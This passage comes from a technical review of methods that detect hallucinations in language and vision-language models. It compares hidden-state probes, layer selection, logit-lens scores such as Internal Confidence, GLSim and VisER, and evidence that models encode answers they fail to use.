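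Wang and colleagues tested several explanations by turning each into a rule for choosing a layer. If an explanation is right, its rule should find layers where probes do well. They trained an MLP on the hidden state at the last generated token of each answer. The table gives the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets for two text-only models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

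| Possible reason why a layer works well | Rule for choosing the layer | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and varied content | Vectors spread most evenly over many directions | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Features that suit the task | Lowest validation loss of a trained probe | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Features that suit the task | Largest gradient relative to the probe's weights | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Features that suit the task | Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 |
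| Compression of redundant detail | Vectors of successive tokens follow the straightest path | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| High effective capacity | Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| High effective capacity, before surface detail returns | First lasting peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally, which can be far smaller than their length. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. If the vectors fill a space of dimension d fairly evenly, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the density

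f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

The average of ln μ is then 1/d, so an average of 0.05 means the intrinsic dimension is about 20. In many dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio μ stays close to 1.

The dimension often peaked in the middle layers and then reached a higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning, while the later one reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares its next token. Their rule selects the earliest peak that is not soon followed by a steady climb to a higher value.

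The rule worked well, but this only weakly supports the explanation, since the dimension could peak near the best layer for other reasons. On question answering, the rule barely beat training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. That method took about 30 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, compared with 10 seconds to compute the intrinsic dimension. The rule had a clearer lead on summaries, where it averaged 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.712 for validation loss.

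### A method for which the layer hardly matters

In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) found instead that their detector, HIDE, performed about equally well at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, both text-only models. They conclude that the signal is spread throughout the network, but the formula for their score suggests a simpler explanation.

HIDE needs no training. It starts from the idea that when a model hallucinates, the hidden states of its output no longer depend on those of the input. The method picks n key tokens from the input and n from the output, with n at most 20. Within each set, it measures the similarity of every pair of hidden states:

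k(x, x′) = exp(−γ ‖x − x′‖²)

Let K and L be the n × n tables of similarities for the input and the output, with zeros on the diagonal. Then

score = (1/n²) · [tr(KL) + sum(K) · sum(L)/n² − (2/n) · sum(KL)]

Here "tr" adds the diagonal entries of a matrix and "sum" adds all of them. A low score counts as a sign of hallucination.

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If γ is tiny, every similarity is close to 1, whatever the hidden states are. Putting 1 for every entry off the diagonal gives

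score = (n − 1)/n²

The score then depends only on the number of tokens. It is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.16 for five, 0.09 for ten and about 0.05 for twenty.

The reported results suggest that HIDE came close to this case. Chatterjee and colleagues also computed a standard estimate of dependence, which cancels out any similarity that all pairs share. On Llama-3-8B it never exceeded 3 × 10⁻¹¹, as expected if the similarities were nearly constant. The HIDE scores on the same data ranged from 0 to 0.25, the same range as (n − 1)/n². Performance also hardly changed when the researchers varied γ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³.

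Since n cannot exceed the length of the answer, HIDE may mostly be flagging long answers, along with one-token answers, which always score zero. Length can be a useful predictor on these datasets because a rambling answer often fails to match a short reference. A reliance on length would explain both the average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 and why the choice of layer doesn't matter. Comparing HIDE with answer length alone would show whether this is right. Without that comparison, HIDE is poor evidence that all layers are equally informative.

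### Why the best layer moves

The remaining studies differ in where they read the vector. A last-layer state is used to predict the next token, so how much it helps a detector probably depends on that token. At the last question position, the next token begins the answer, and for most of HALP's questions it is probably "yes" or "no". The last layer has to represent the choice between them. If the choice is close, the answer is more likely to be wrong. This may be why the last layer did nearly as well as any other in HALP.

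Wang and colleagues read their vectors at the end of a finished answer, where the next token may be an end marker or the start of an unnecessary sentence. Bhatnagar and colleagues' main detector reads every token of the question, and at most of those positions the last layer is predicting another word of the question. In both cases, doubt about the answer matters less to the next-token prediction, so the last layer is less likely to represent it. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but if it is correct, the last layer should predict hallucination best just before the word that decides whether the answer is right.

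Wang and colleagues improved detection on average for every method they tried by moving the reading point from the last generated token to the end of the first sentence. The gain was much larger for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence. Llama often continued until it reached the length limit, so a probe at its last token reads a state affected by all the extra text. For example, when asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then noted that both were American and ended with "yes".

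The amount of text given to the detector also matters. When Bhatnagar and colleagues gave their detector the answer as well as the question, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B. A system that must decide before the model writes anything cannot get that gain.

All of these scores apply to whole answers. The best layer for predicting whether an answer will contain a hallucination may not be the best one for detecting whether a single word in it, such as "dog", is hallucinated.

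### Reading several layers at once

If different layers contain different signs of hallucination, a detector that combines layers should outperform one that uses a single layer. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) tested this in *EnsemHalDet* with three VLMs and two sets of image questions, CRAG-MM (3,874 questions) and MMMU-Pro (1,730). They counted every answer that GPT-4o-mini judged incorrect as a hallucination. About 80% of the CRAG-MM answers were judged incorrect, so the task there was closer to spotting the few correct ones.

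One detection method averages each layer's hidden states over all generated tokens and trains a logistic regression on the result. It does the same for the output of each attention head. It ranks these detectors on one part of the validation data, then uses another part to add them one at a time, stopping at ten or when the combination no longer improves. A final logistic regression combines the selected detectors' outputs into one score, a technique called stacking.

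Before training on hidden states, they also compressed each vector with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. This reduced each vector in the Llama and Qwen models from about 4,000 numbers to 128. The table compares the AUROC of their hidden-state detectors with that of MIND, an older detector that uses an MLP on the last layer.

| Data and model | MIND, last layer | Best single layer, no PCA | Best single layer, PCA | Stacked layers, PCA |
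|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.830 | 0.775 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.817 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.866 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.686 | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.801 | 0.761 | 0.801 | 0.826 |

On CRAG-MM, stacking several layers scored within 0.003 of the best single layer. On MMMU-Pro, stacking gained 0.015 to 0.025, but the test set had only about 173 questions, and repeated runs typically varied by more than these gains. The layers of these VLMs seem to contain largely overlapping information about whether an answer is wrong, at least for this kind of probe.

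PCA made a much bigger difference, adding about 0.09 to 0.10 on CRAG-MM. With around 3,100 training examples, a probe on the full vector has more weights than examples and can easily fit noise. The best single layer scored below MIND's last layer in all six comparisons without PCA, but with PCA it scored higher in four and tied in one. Whether the last layer looks better or worse can therefore depend on how the vectors are compressed. The comparison with MIND also doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice, because MIND uses a different classifier and combines the average state with the last token's.

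Stacking helped more with attention heads than with hidden states. On CRAG-MM, it achieved an AUROC 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the best single head. One head's output is a small part of what a layer computes, so combining several heads adds more information than combining several complete hidden states. Miyazato and colleagues also found that extracting hidden states from all layers during generation raised the average time per answer from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds.

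Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, used changes between layers as signals in their own right. Their detector computes 74 features for an answer, 62 of which come from HalluShift, an earlier detector for text-only models. One of the new features compares an early text layer with a late one:

c = (cos(h_early, h_late) + 1) / 2

The cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so c runs from 0 to 1. Nath and colleagues expect c to be low when the model loses information about the image as it processes the text. They include 1 − c as a separate feature, although it adds no information beyond c. Other features measure how concentrated attention is in the last three attention layers, how confident the model is in its words and how often it repeats itself.

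The detector splits a caption into objects, attributes and relations and scores each separately, so it could flag "dog" without flagging "sofa". Nath and colleagues report that it improves AUROC on captions by up to 64% over HalluShift. HalluShift was designed for text, so it is an easier baseline than a probe on the VLM's last layer. The detector also receives each item's relative position in the caption, and hallucinations tend to come late. Testing it without this position feature would show how much the changes between layers contribute.

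## What do image tokens say when read through the model's vocabulary?

Training a probe requires labelled examples. Some detectors need no training because they use the model's own output layer, or the similarity between its hidden states, to test whether the image tokens support a word such as "dog". Researchers still have to choose layers, a threshold and a few other settings.

### The logit lens and Internal Confidence

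The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for text models in 2020. If W_U is the output layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the lens computes

p(word | i, l) = softmax(W_U · h_l(i))[word]

The lens turns h_l(i), the hidden state at position i after layer l, into probabilities over the model's vocabulary. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) applied it to image positions in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. An object's name usually had a higher probability at the patches where the object was visible, even though VLM training does not directly push an image token towards the word for what it shows. Using only these probabilities, the researchers separated objects from their background with 76% of pixels correct, compared with 67% for a map based on the model's attention weights.

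To score a whole image, they took the highest probability at any patch and any layer, which they call Internal Confidence:

c(word) = max over i and l of p(word | i, l)

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, a word's score is the maximum of 576 × 32 = 18,432 probabilities, one for each image patch at each layer. Suppose the highest probability for "sofa" is 0.9 and the highest for "dog" is 0.04, at a cushion patch after layer 26. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for LLaVA, which would flag "dog" as a hallucination and accept "sofa". The caption cannot affect the image positions, so "dog" gets 0.04 wherever it appears in the caption.

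On captions of 5,000 COCO images, the score raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.83 for InstructBLIP and from 0.47 to 0.68 for LLaVA, compared with using the probability that the model gave the word when writing it. On 500 images, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 0.73 to 0.83 for Cambrian-1.

The output-probability baseline for LLaVA was unusually weak in the original study. Three later studies of the same model measured an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 for output probability and 0.73 to 0.74 for Internal Confidence, so the advantage was 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.21 in the original.

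Jiang and colleagues also edited the image tokens to see whether the captions changed. They took a vector t for the object's name from the language model. Wherever an image token's state h had a positive dot product with t, they replaced it with

h − α · (h · t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, the new state has no component along t. For LLaVA, the researchers used α = 3.5, which pushes that component well past zero in the opposite direction. The edit removed 86% of hallucinated objects but only 7% of correct ones, so changes at the image positions can stop a hallucination. But a push that strong might suppress any weakly supported word, even one that came from the language prior, so the experiment doesn't show that traces of the object in the image tokens caused the hallucination.

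### Where the vocabulary misleads

An object can score low under the lens because the image tokens give a higher probability to a different name for it. "Person" often scores low, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because the model represents people with more specific words such as "skier" or "girl". Names made up of several tokens cause a different problem. Internal Confidence uses only the highest probability among those tokens, so a photograph of a dog could raise the score for "hot dog".

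The logit lens also doesn't account for what a word refers to. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes someone's hair as green when only their jacket is. The output layer uses the same row for "green" in both cases, so the jacket patches support the wrong answer. The paper found that the logit lens did little better than chance on questions about attributes, comparisons and spatial relations.

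Some image tokens don't decode to anything relevant. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the most probable word at each layer for the image tokens of 500 COCO photographs, using five models from the LLaVA, Shikra, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL families. A typical useful token decodes to nonsense in early layers and to a relevant word later. In one LLaVA example, a patch showing a phone decoded to "phone" after layer 20. But two background patches in the same picture decoded mostly to "kwiet" throughout, and received a large share of the attention.

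Chen and colleagues call these "inert tokens" and the problem "vocabulary hijacking". To find them, they first took the most frequent word in each image token's sequence and computed

score = dominance × frequency × attention

Dominance is the share of an image token's sequence taken up by its most frequent word. On logarithmic scales, frequency reflects how many other image tokens have the same most frequent word, and attention reflects how much attention the token receives during the first ten steps of writing. This score is averaged for each word, and words with unusually high averages, such as "kwiet", are kept. An image token counts as inert if these words make up a large enough share of its sequence.

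The high attention is partly built into this definition, since attention is one of its three factors, but the link to errors is not. Among the 300 attention heads that attend most to the image, inert tokens received a larger share of that attention for hallucinated words than for correct ones. This is a correlation, and it concerns attention more than the lens. A patch that decodes to "kwiet" adds almost nothing to the Internal Confidence score for "dog" or "lamp", so inert tokens are more likely to hide evidence of a real object than to create evidence for an absent one.

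Taking the maximum can cause the opposite error, a high score for an absent object, because a single misleading value among 18,432 is enough to make the dog seem present.

### Comparing hidden states instead

Phukan and colleagues replaced the fixed row for a word with the hidden state at the word itself, which reflects the question and the rest of the answer. Their score, Contextual Lens, averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens and finds the most similar image patch:

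score = max over i of cos(h(answer), h(patch i))

They tested it on short answers to questions from HQH, a hallucination benchmark. They used 250 questions of each type to choose the layers and another 250 for the test. The table gives the average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Question type | Chance | Logit lens | Output probability | Contextual Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
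| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Contextual Lens did better than the logit lens on every type, but it barely beat output probability on relations and lost to it on counts. For counts, a patch that shows a person has little in common with the word "two". In one picture, the answers "3" and "2" to a question about the number of people scored 0.891 and 0.892. On the other model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, Contextual Lens clearly beat output probability only on comparisons, and lost to it on counts, environments and text in the image.

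The word's own state can also reflect a visual mistake. If the model mistook a blanket for a dog, the state at "dog" may resemble the state at the blanket patch.

Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, kept the similarity but used the logit lens to choose the patches. Their local score takes the K patches with the highest probability for the word and averages their similarity to the word's hidden state. Their global score compares the same hidden state with the one at the last token of the instruction, which comes after the image and can summarise the whole scene:

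local = average of cos(h(patch), h(word)) over the K chosen patches

global = cos(h(last instruction token), h(word))

GLSim = w · global + (1 − w) · local

A w of about 0.6 worked best. Park and Li give two examples of why they combine the global and local scores. In a picture of a birthday party, a model mentioned a dining table that wasn't there. The global score was too high, probably because parties usually have tables, but the local score was low. In a picture of a motorcycle, a model invented a handbag. The local score was too high, probably because the leather seat looked like a bag, but the global score was low.

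On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO images, the local score reached an AUROC of 0.788, the global score 0.793 and the two combined 0.837. The logit lens was better at choosing patches than at scoring words directly. When Park and Li used attention weight instead of the logit lens to choose the patches, the local score's AUROC fell to 0.663.

### A four-patch example

Suppose the sofa in the photograph has a rumpled blanket on it, and the image is divided into four patches. The caption mentions a lamp, which is in the photograph, and a dog, which is not. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, come from a single layer.

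| Patch | Probability of "dog" | Similarity to "dog" | Probability of "lamp" | Similarity to "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Cushion | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Lamp | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Wall | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Internal Confidence is 0.62 for "dog" and 0.55 for "lamp". Both scores are above the threshold of 0.1, so the method accepts both words and misses the hallucination. The blanket patch can have a high probability for "dog" even if the match is poor, because softmax probabilities only reflect how well "dog" fits relative to other words. If every word fits the patch badly, "dog" can get most of the probability by fitting slightly less badly.

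With K = 2, GLSim's local score averages the similarity over the two patches where the word is most probable. For "dog", these are the blanket and the cushion, so the score is (0.20 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.18. For "lamp", they are the lamp and the cushion, so the score is (0.40 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.23. A threshold of 0.3 correctly flags "dog" as hallucinated but also wrongly flags "lamp", because the lamp fills only one patch and the average includes an unrelated one.

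In this example, the local score would classify the objects correctly with a threshold of 0.2, but no threshold would work for Internal Confidence because it ranks the dog above the lamp. Park and Li found that K = 32 worked best in LLaVA, probably because fewer patches left out parts of the object and more patches included irrelevant areas.

### Reading the instruction

The words of an instruction such as "Describe this image" name no objects, but their hidden states can draw on every image token. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to these hidden states and found that they separated real from hallucinated objects better than those of the image tokens did.

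Their score has two parts. The first finds the highest probability of the word at any instruction token j, whose hidden state is z_j, and multiplies it by GLSim's local score:

confidence = max over j of softmax(W_U · z_j / 10)[word]

part 1 = confidence × local

The division by 10 flattens the probabilities so that one overconfident position matters less. For the second part, they choose the four instruction tokens with the highest probability for the word. They average the hidden states to get z̄ and the probabilities to get p̄, and compare z̄ with the word's own hidden state h:

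part 2 = (2 − ‖h − z̄‖ / ‖h‖) × p̄

final score = 0.4 · part 1 + 0.6 · part 2

The flattening makes the scores tiny. For LLaVA, Lai and colleagues flagged a word if its score was below 0.0000094. The score is therefore useful only for ranking words, not as the probability that an object is present.

Most of the full score's performance comes from the highest instruction-token probability. On COCO captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, this probability alone had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.810 for the full score. Multiplying Internal Confidence by this probability raised AUROC from 0.677 to 0.788 on the same model and from 0.735 to 0.839 on LLaVA.

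Lai and colleagues conclude that the instruction tokens filter out misleading information from the image. The scores could also mean that these positions represent what the model is about to describe. A word with a low probability there may have entered the caption later, prompted by text the model had already written. Editing the instruction tokens and checking whether the caption changes would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include this test.

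The score also did better than the other lens scores on CLEVR, a set of questions about the colours, materials and positions of computer-generated shapes. Its AUROC was 0.777 for Qwen3-VL but only 0.623 for LLaVA, which often answered these questions wrongly. Internal Confidence scored 0.561 and 0.417 for the same two models. Internal Confidence was also near chance for most models on POPE, but the word scored there seems to be "yes" or "no", and there is no reason to expect an image patch to decode to either. The POPE result is therefore weak evidence of how well Internal Confidence detects absent objects.

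### Setting the image against the caption

A hallucinated word can fit the scene and still owe more to the caption than to the image. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, tried to measure both sources of support. Their first component, Visual Evidence, starts with GLSim's idea of comparing the word with the end of the prompt. It then reduces the result if the image patches give the word little probability:

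evidence = cos(h(end of prompt), h(word)) · σ(M / τ)

Here M is the sum of the word's logit-lens probabilities over all patches, τ is the average of M on a separate set of images, and σ is the logistic function. Since M cannot be negative, σ(M/τ) is at least 0.5, so a word with no support from any patch still keeps half of its similarity.

The second component, Visual Reliance, compares support from the image with support from the caption so far:

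reliance = S_image / (S_image + S_text)

S_image is the average similarity between the word and the patches, with more weight on patches that give the word a higher probability. S_text is the average similarity between the word and the K most similar tokens earlier in the caption. S_text uses the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The final score is a weighted average of the two components, and performance peaked with K = 10 and a weight of about 0.4 on evidence.

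The two components help detect different kinds of error. A model mentioned toothbrushes in a bathroom that had none. The word fitted the scene, but its low reliance revealed the error. In a skateboarding picture, "ski" had high reliance because of the poles and body movement, but its low evidence score showed that the word was probably wrong.

When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also replaced the photographs with blank images, the AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.714 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Shuffling the patches lowered it less, to 0.780 and 0.749. They take the drops as a sign that the score depends on coherent visual evidence. But the smaller model's AUROC of 0.714 with blank images means that much of its score does not come from the picture.

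One possible source is the formula for S_text. Once the caption has at least ten tokens, each new token can raise the average of the ten most similar ones but cannot lower it, so reliance tends to fall as the caption gets longer. Hallucinations also tend to come late in the caption.

In another test, the researchers removed the caption's support, and reliance fell to an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This follows from the formula, because reliance is practically 1 for every word when S_text is zero. The test therefore cannot show whether S_text measures the influence of the caption.

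### How much the newer scores gain

Three of the studies tested several of these scores on COCO captions. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.637 | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.641 | 0.655 |
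| Internal Confidence | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.739 | 0.677 | 0.648 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.754 | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.713 |
| GLSim | 0.837 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| Instruction Lens Score | – | 0.869 | – | 0.810 | – |
| VisER | – | – | 0.862 | – | 0.801 |

On LLaVA, GLSim beats Internal Confidence by about 0.1 in all three studies, and the two newest scores add another 0.02 to 0.04. On the Qwen models, Internal Confidence is little or no better than output probability, and GLSim loses much of its lead. A score that works well on LLaVA may therefore be a poor choice for a newer model.

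In each study, the best-performing score was the one being introduced, so independent tests matter here. The studies also report AUPRC values above 0.9, which are less impressive than they look because correct mentions are treated as the positive class. In Lai and colleagues' test, only about 11% of Qwen3-VL's object mentions were hallucinations, so chance level is already about 0.89.

The best layers were mostly near the end of the model. For LLaVA, which has 32 layers, GLSim worked best with image states from layer 32 and word states from layer 31. Lai and colleagues read the instruction tokens at layer 31, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues got their best results with image states from layer 32. Most of the gain over output probability therefore seems to come from reading other positions rather than much earlier layers. No attention step follows the last layer, so the image vectors that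 work best for GLSim and VisER on LLaVA can no longer affect what the model writes.

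## Does the model hold the right answer when it gives the wrong one?

A VLM is asked the colour of a red traffic light in a photograph and answers "green". Either the image tokens contain no usable evidence that the light is red, or they contain it and the later steps fail to use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the model's vectors contain evidence against it only in the second.

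There is fairly good evidence that, for simple properties such as colour, models with about 7 billion parameters more often fail to use the information they have than lack it. Researchers know much less about why the models don't use it.

### Accuracy at three points in the pipeline

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on vectors taken after the vision encoder, after the projection and at the output of the language model. At each point they averaged the vectors into one per image. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, to check that a probe's success came from the vectors and not from its own capacity to learn the task. The table gives the probes' accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the accuracy of the model's written answers.

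| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

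On dog breeds, a probe could recover the correct answer after the projection in nearly nine cases out of ten, but the model wrote it in only two out of ten. In the related model LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised written accuracy from 31% to 49%, but this was still well below the accuracy of the projection probe, which stayed at about 87%.

Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the model's errors. Only 0.17% of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds, so the language model had little chance to learn which visual pattern goes with which name. The probes, by contrast, were trained on labelled photographs of these same breeds. A model can therefore contain information that it doesn't use because it never learned how.

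The pattern reverses for spatial relations. Information loss in the encoder, which is the study's explanation, cannot fully explain this, because the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 wrote the right relation 74% of the time, compared with 50.5% for its encoder probe. A text-only language model got 25.6% without the image, so guessing from the words doesn't explain the difference. As with mPLUG-Owl in the study of canonical colour, the encoder must have held information that the probe missed, perhaps because averaging the patch vectors obscures where things are.

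### Looking for evidence error by error

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the evidence is present when a model gets a particular question wrong, which average accuracies don't show. Using a method called VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), they asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. The photographs came from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that records the properties of outlined objects. Each question listed the 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes the model could choose from.

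VELens applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's outline, but uses the ranks of words instead of their probabilities. The score for "red" at one patch and one layer is

score = share of the competing colour words that rank below "red"

Suppose, at one patch of the traffic light, "green" ranks 12th in the vocabulary, "red" 40th, and the other nine colours lower still. "Red" ranks above nine of its ten competitors, so its score is 0.9. (VELens also counts variants of each word, such as "Red" with a capital letter.) The method averages the scores over the patches to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the object is red. The researchers trained the regression on values marked as present or absent in the dataset.

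A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its most accurate version compares the attention weights from the object's name in the question to patches inside and outside the outline. VELens counts the evidence as present only if both probes find it.

Ranks worked much better than probabilities. For colours in LLaVA, the rank-based probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for Internal Confidence within the same outline. A linear probe on the hidden states came closer to the rank-based probe, at 0.93, and on Qwen these two probes differed by only 0.02. Combining the rank-based and attention-based probes gave an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen across all three properties.

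Veikherman and colleagues then applied the probes to the questions the models got wrong. They found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### How wrong could these estimates be?

The probe might find evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is, so the researchers also derived bounds. For the lower bound, they added noise to the object's pixels, enough to weaken the evidence while leaving the object recognisable, and ran the probe again. If u is the true share of errors with unused evidence, then

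u ≥ 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise. The derivation assumes that, when evidence is truly missing from the original image tokens, the probe reports this at least as often as it does for the noisy images. If so, it correctly reports missing evidence in at least 69% of such cases. These cases can make up at most 15.6% of all errors, so

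0.69 × (1 − u) ≤ 0.156

This puts u at 77.5% or more, and the same calculation gives at least 61.0% for Qwen. Blurring everything except the object gives an upper bound, but it raised LLaVA's detection rate by only about two percentage points, so the bound is close to 100% and rules out little.

The assumption behind the lower bound is doubtful because a model's vectors can indicate an object's usual colour even when the picture contains no colour, as the greyscale bananas in the study of canonical colour showed. A probe could therefore find "yellow" in the vectors for a banana whose actual colour the model failed to encode. Adding noise doesn't test for this properly, because it makes the banana harder to recognise as well as hiding its colour.

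By the same arithmetic, though, unused evidence could be present in fewer than half of LLaVA's errors only if the probe detected evidence in roughly 70% of the cases that had none. For Qwen, 40% would be enough, so its result is less secure.

Another problem is that VELens tests the right answer without requiring it to rank above the wrong one. In the traffic light example, "red" scores 0.9 even though "green" ranks higher. If the model then answers "green", its answer follows the stronger evidence in its image tokens, and the mistake is closer to a failure of perception than a failure to use what it encoded. Running the probe on the wrong answers too would show how common this is.

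Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The researchers merged the dataset's descriptions into 11 colours, so "off white" became grey and "beige" became white. A model that calls an off-white wall white is marked wrong, though its image tokens may well support both "white" and "grey".

In Qwen, evidence for colours became much easier to read near the last layers, when few attention steps remained to pass it to the answer. Earlier layers must also have held this information, since the image positions receive nothing new about the picture. They perhaps held it in a form further from the model's vocabulary.

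*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It compares hidden states for pictures with unusual colours, such as a blue banana, with those for standard versions. In ten VLMs, the unusual colour changed the hidden states about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, with ratios of average distance from 0.81 to 1.20. But the distance doesn't show that the states changed in a direction that later layers could use to identify the colour as blue.

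### Raising attention to the object

If the model has the evidence but doesn't use it, directing more attention to that evidence should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention score of every patch inside the object's outline, before the softmax, in all layers and heads. This multiplies each patch's weight relative to everything outside the outline by e², or about 7.4. They chose the strength so that fewer than 5% of correct answers became wrong.

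The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. This is the study's best support for its diagnosis, because the test changes how the model processes the image instead of only reading from that processing. However, the model may already have been closer to the right answer in the errors with evidence, so almost any disturbance would have corrected them more easily. Raising attention to an unrelated part of the image would help rule that out. The method also requires someone to outline the object, so it can't yet correct errors in ordinary use.

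### Recognising an object without recalling the facts

Some questions need knowledge as well as visual evidence. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven VLMs about things such as Stonehenge, either naming them in the question or only showing a picture. They kept a question only if the model could identify the object, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image.

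The models answered 84.7% of questions correctly on average when given only the name, and 42.1% when given only the picture. The filter somewhat favours the name condition, because it keeps questions that the model had already answered with the name in the prompt. But the gap was large even for simple sums with a handwritten digit, where accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%. It was also large for GPT-4V, a commercial model from 2023.

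These models could identify the object and could state the fact, but often failed to state the fact when the question didn't name the object. The right answer may be entirely absent from these failed runs. Ashok and colleagues found some support for this in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. They compared its hidden states with those from a run where the question also named the object, and found less similarity when the model failed than when it succeeded. They suggest that the states in failed runs lacked a strong enough signal to trigger recall of the fact.

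Linear probes on the hidden states still detected the failures with over 92% accuracy. The researchers also trained probes on other datasets and used them to decide which questions the model should answer. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, using probes instead of output probabilities raised the share of questions answered from 58% to 67% and lowered the error rate from 42% to 39%. On the three other datasets, the system answered more questions but made slightly more errors among them.

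### The right answer at a middle layer

VELens looks for evidence at the image positions. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) looks for the answer itself at the last text position, where the model predicts its reply. The study covers 200 errors per model on POPE's adversarial questions. An error has an "Encoded Answer Signal" if the logit lens gives the correct answer as the most probable word in at least one layer of a chosen window.

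The signal was present in most errors. Zhang then used activation patching to test whether it affected the output. The table gives both results.

| Model | Layers searched | Errors with the right answer at some layer | Answers corrected by patching | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–24 of 32 | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10–21 of 28 | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
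| InternVL3-8B | 6–26 of 28 | 68.5% | at most 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer in their middle layers and that this encoding doesn't drive the prediction, but neither claim is well established.

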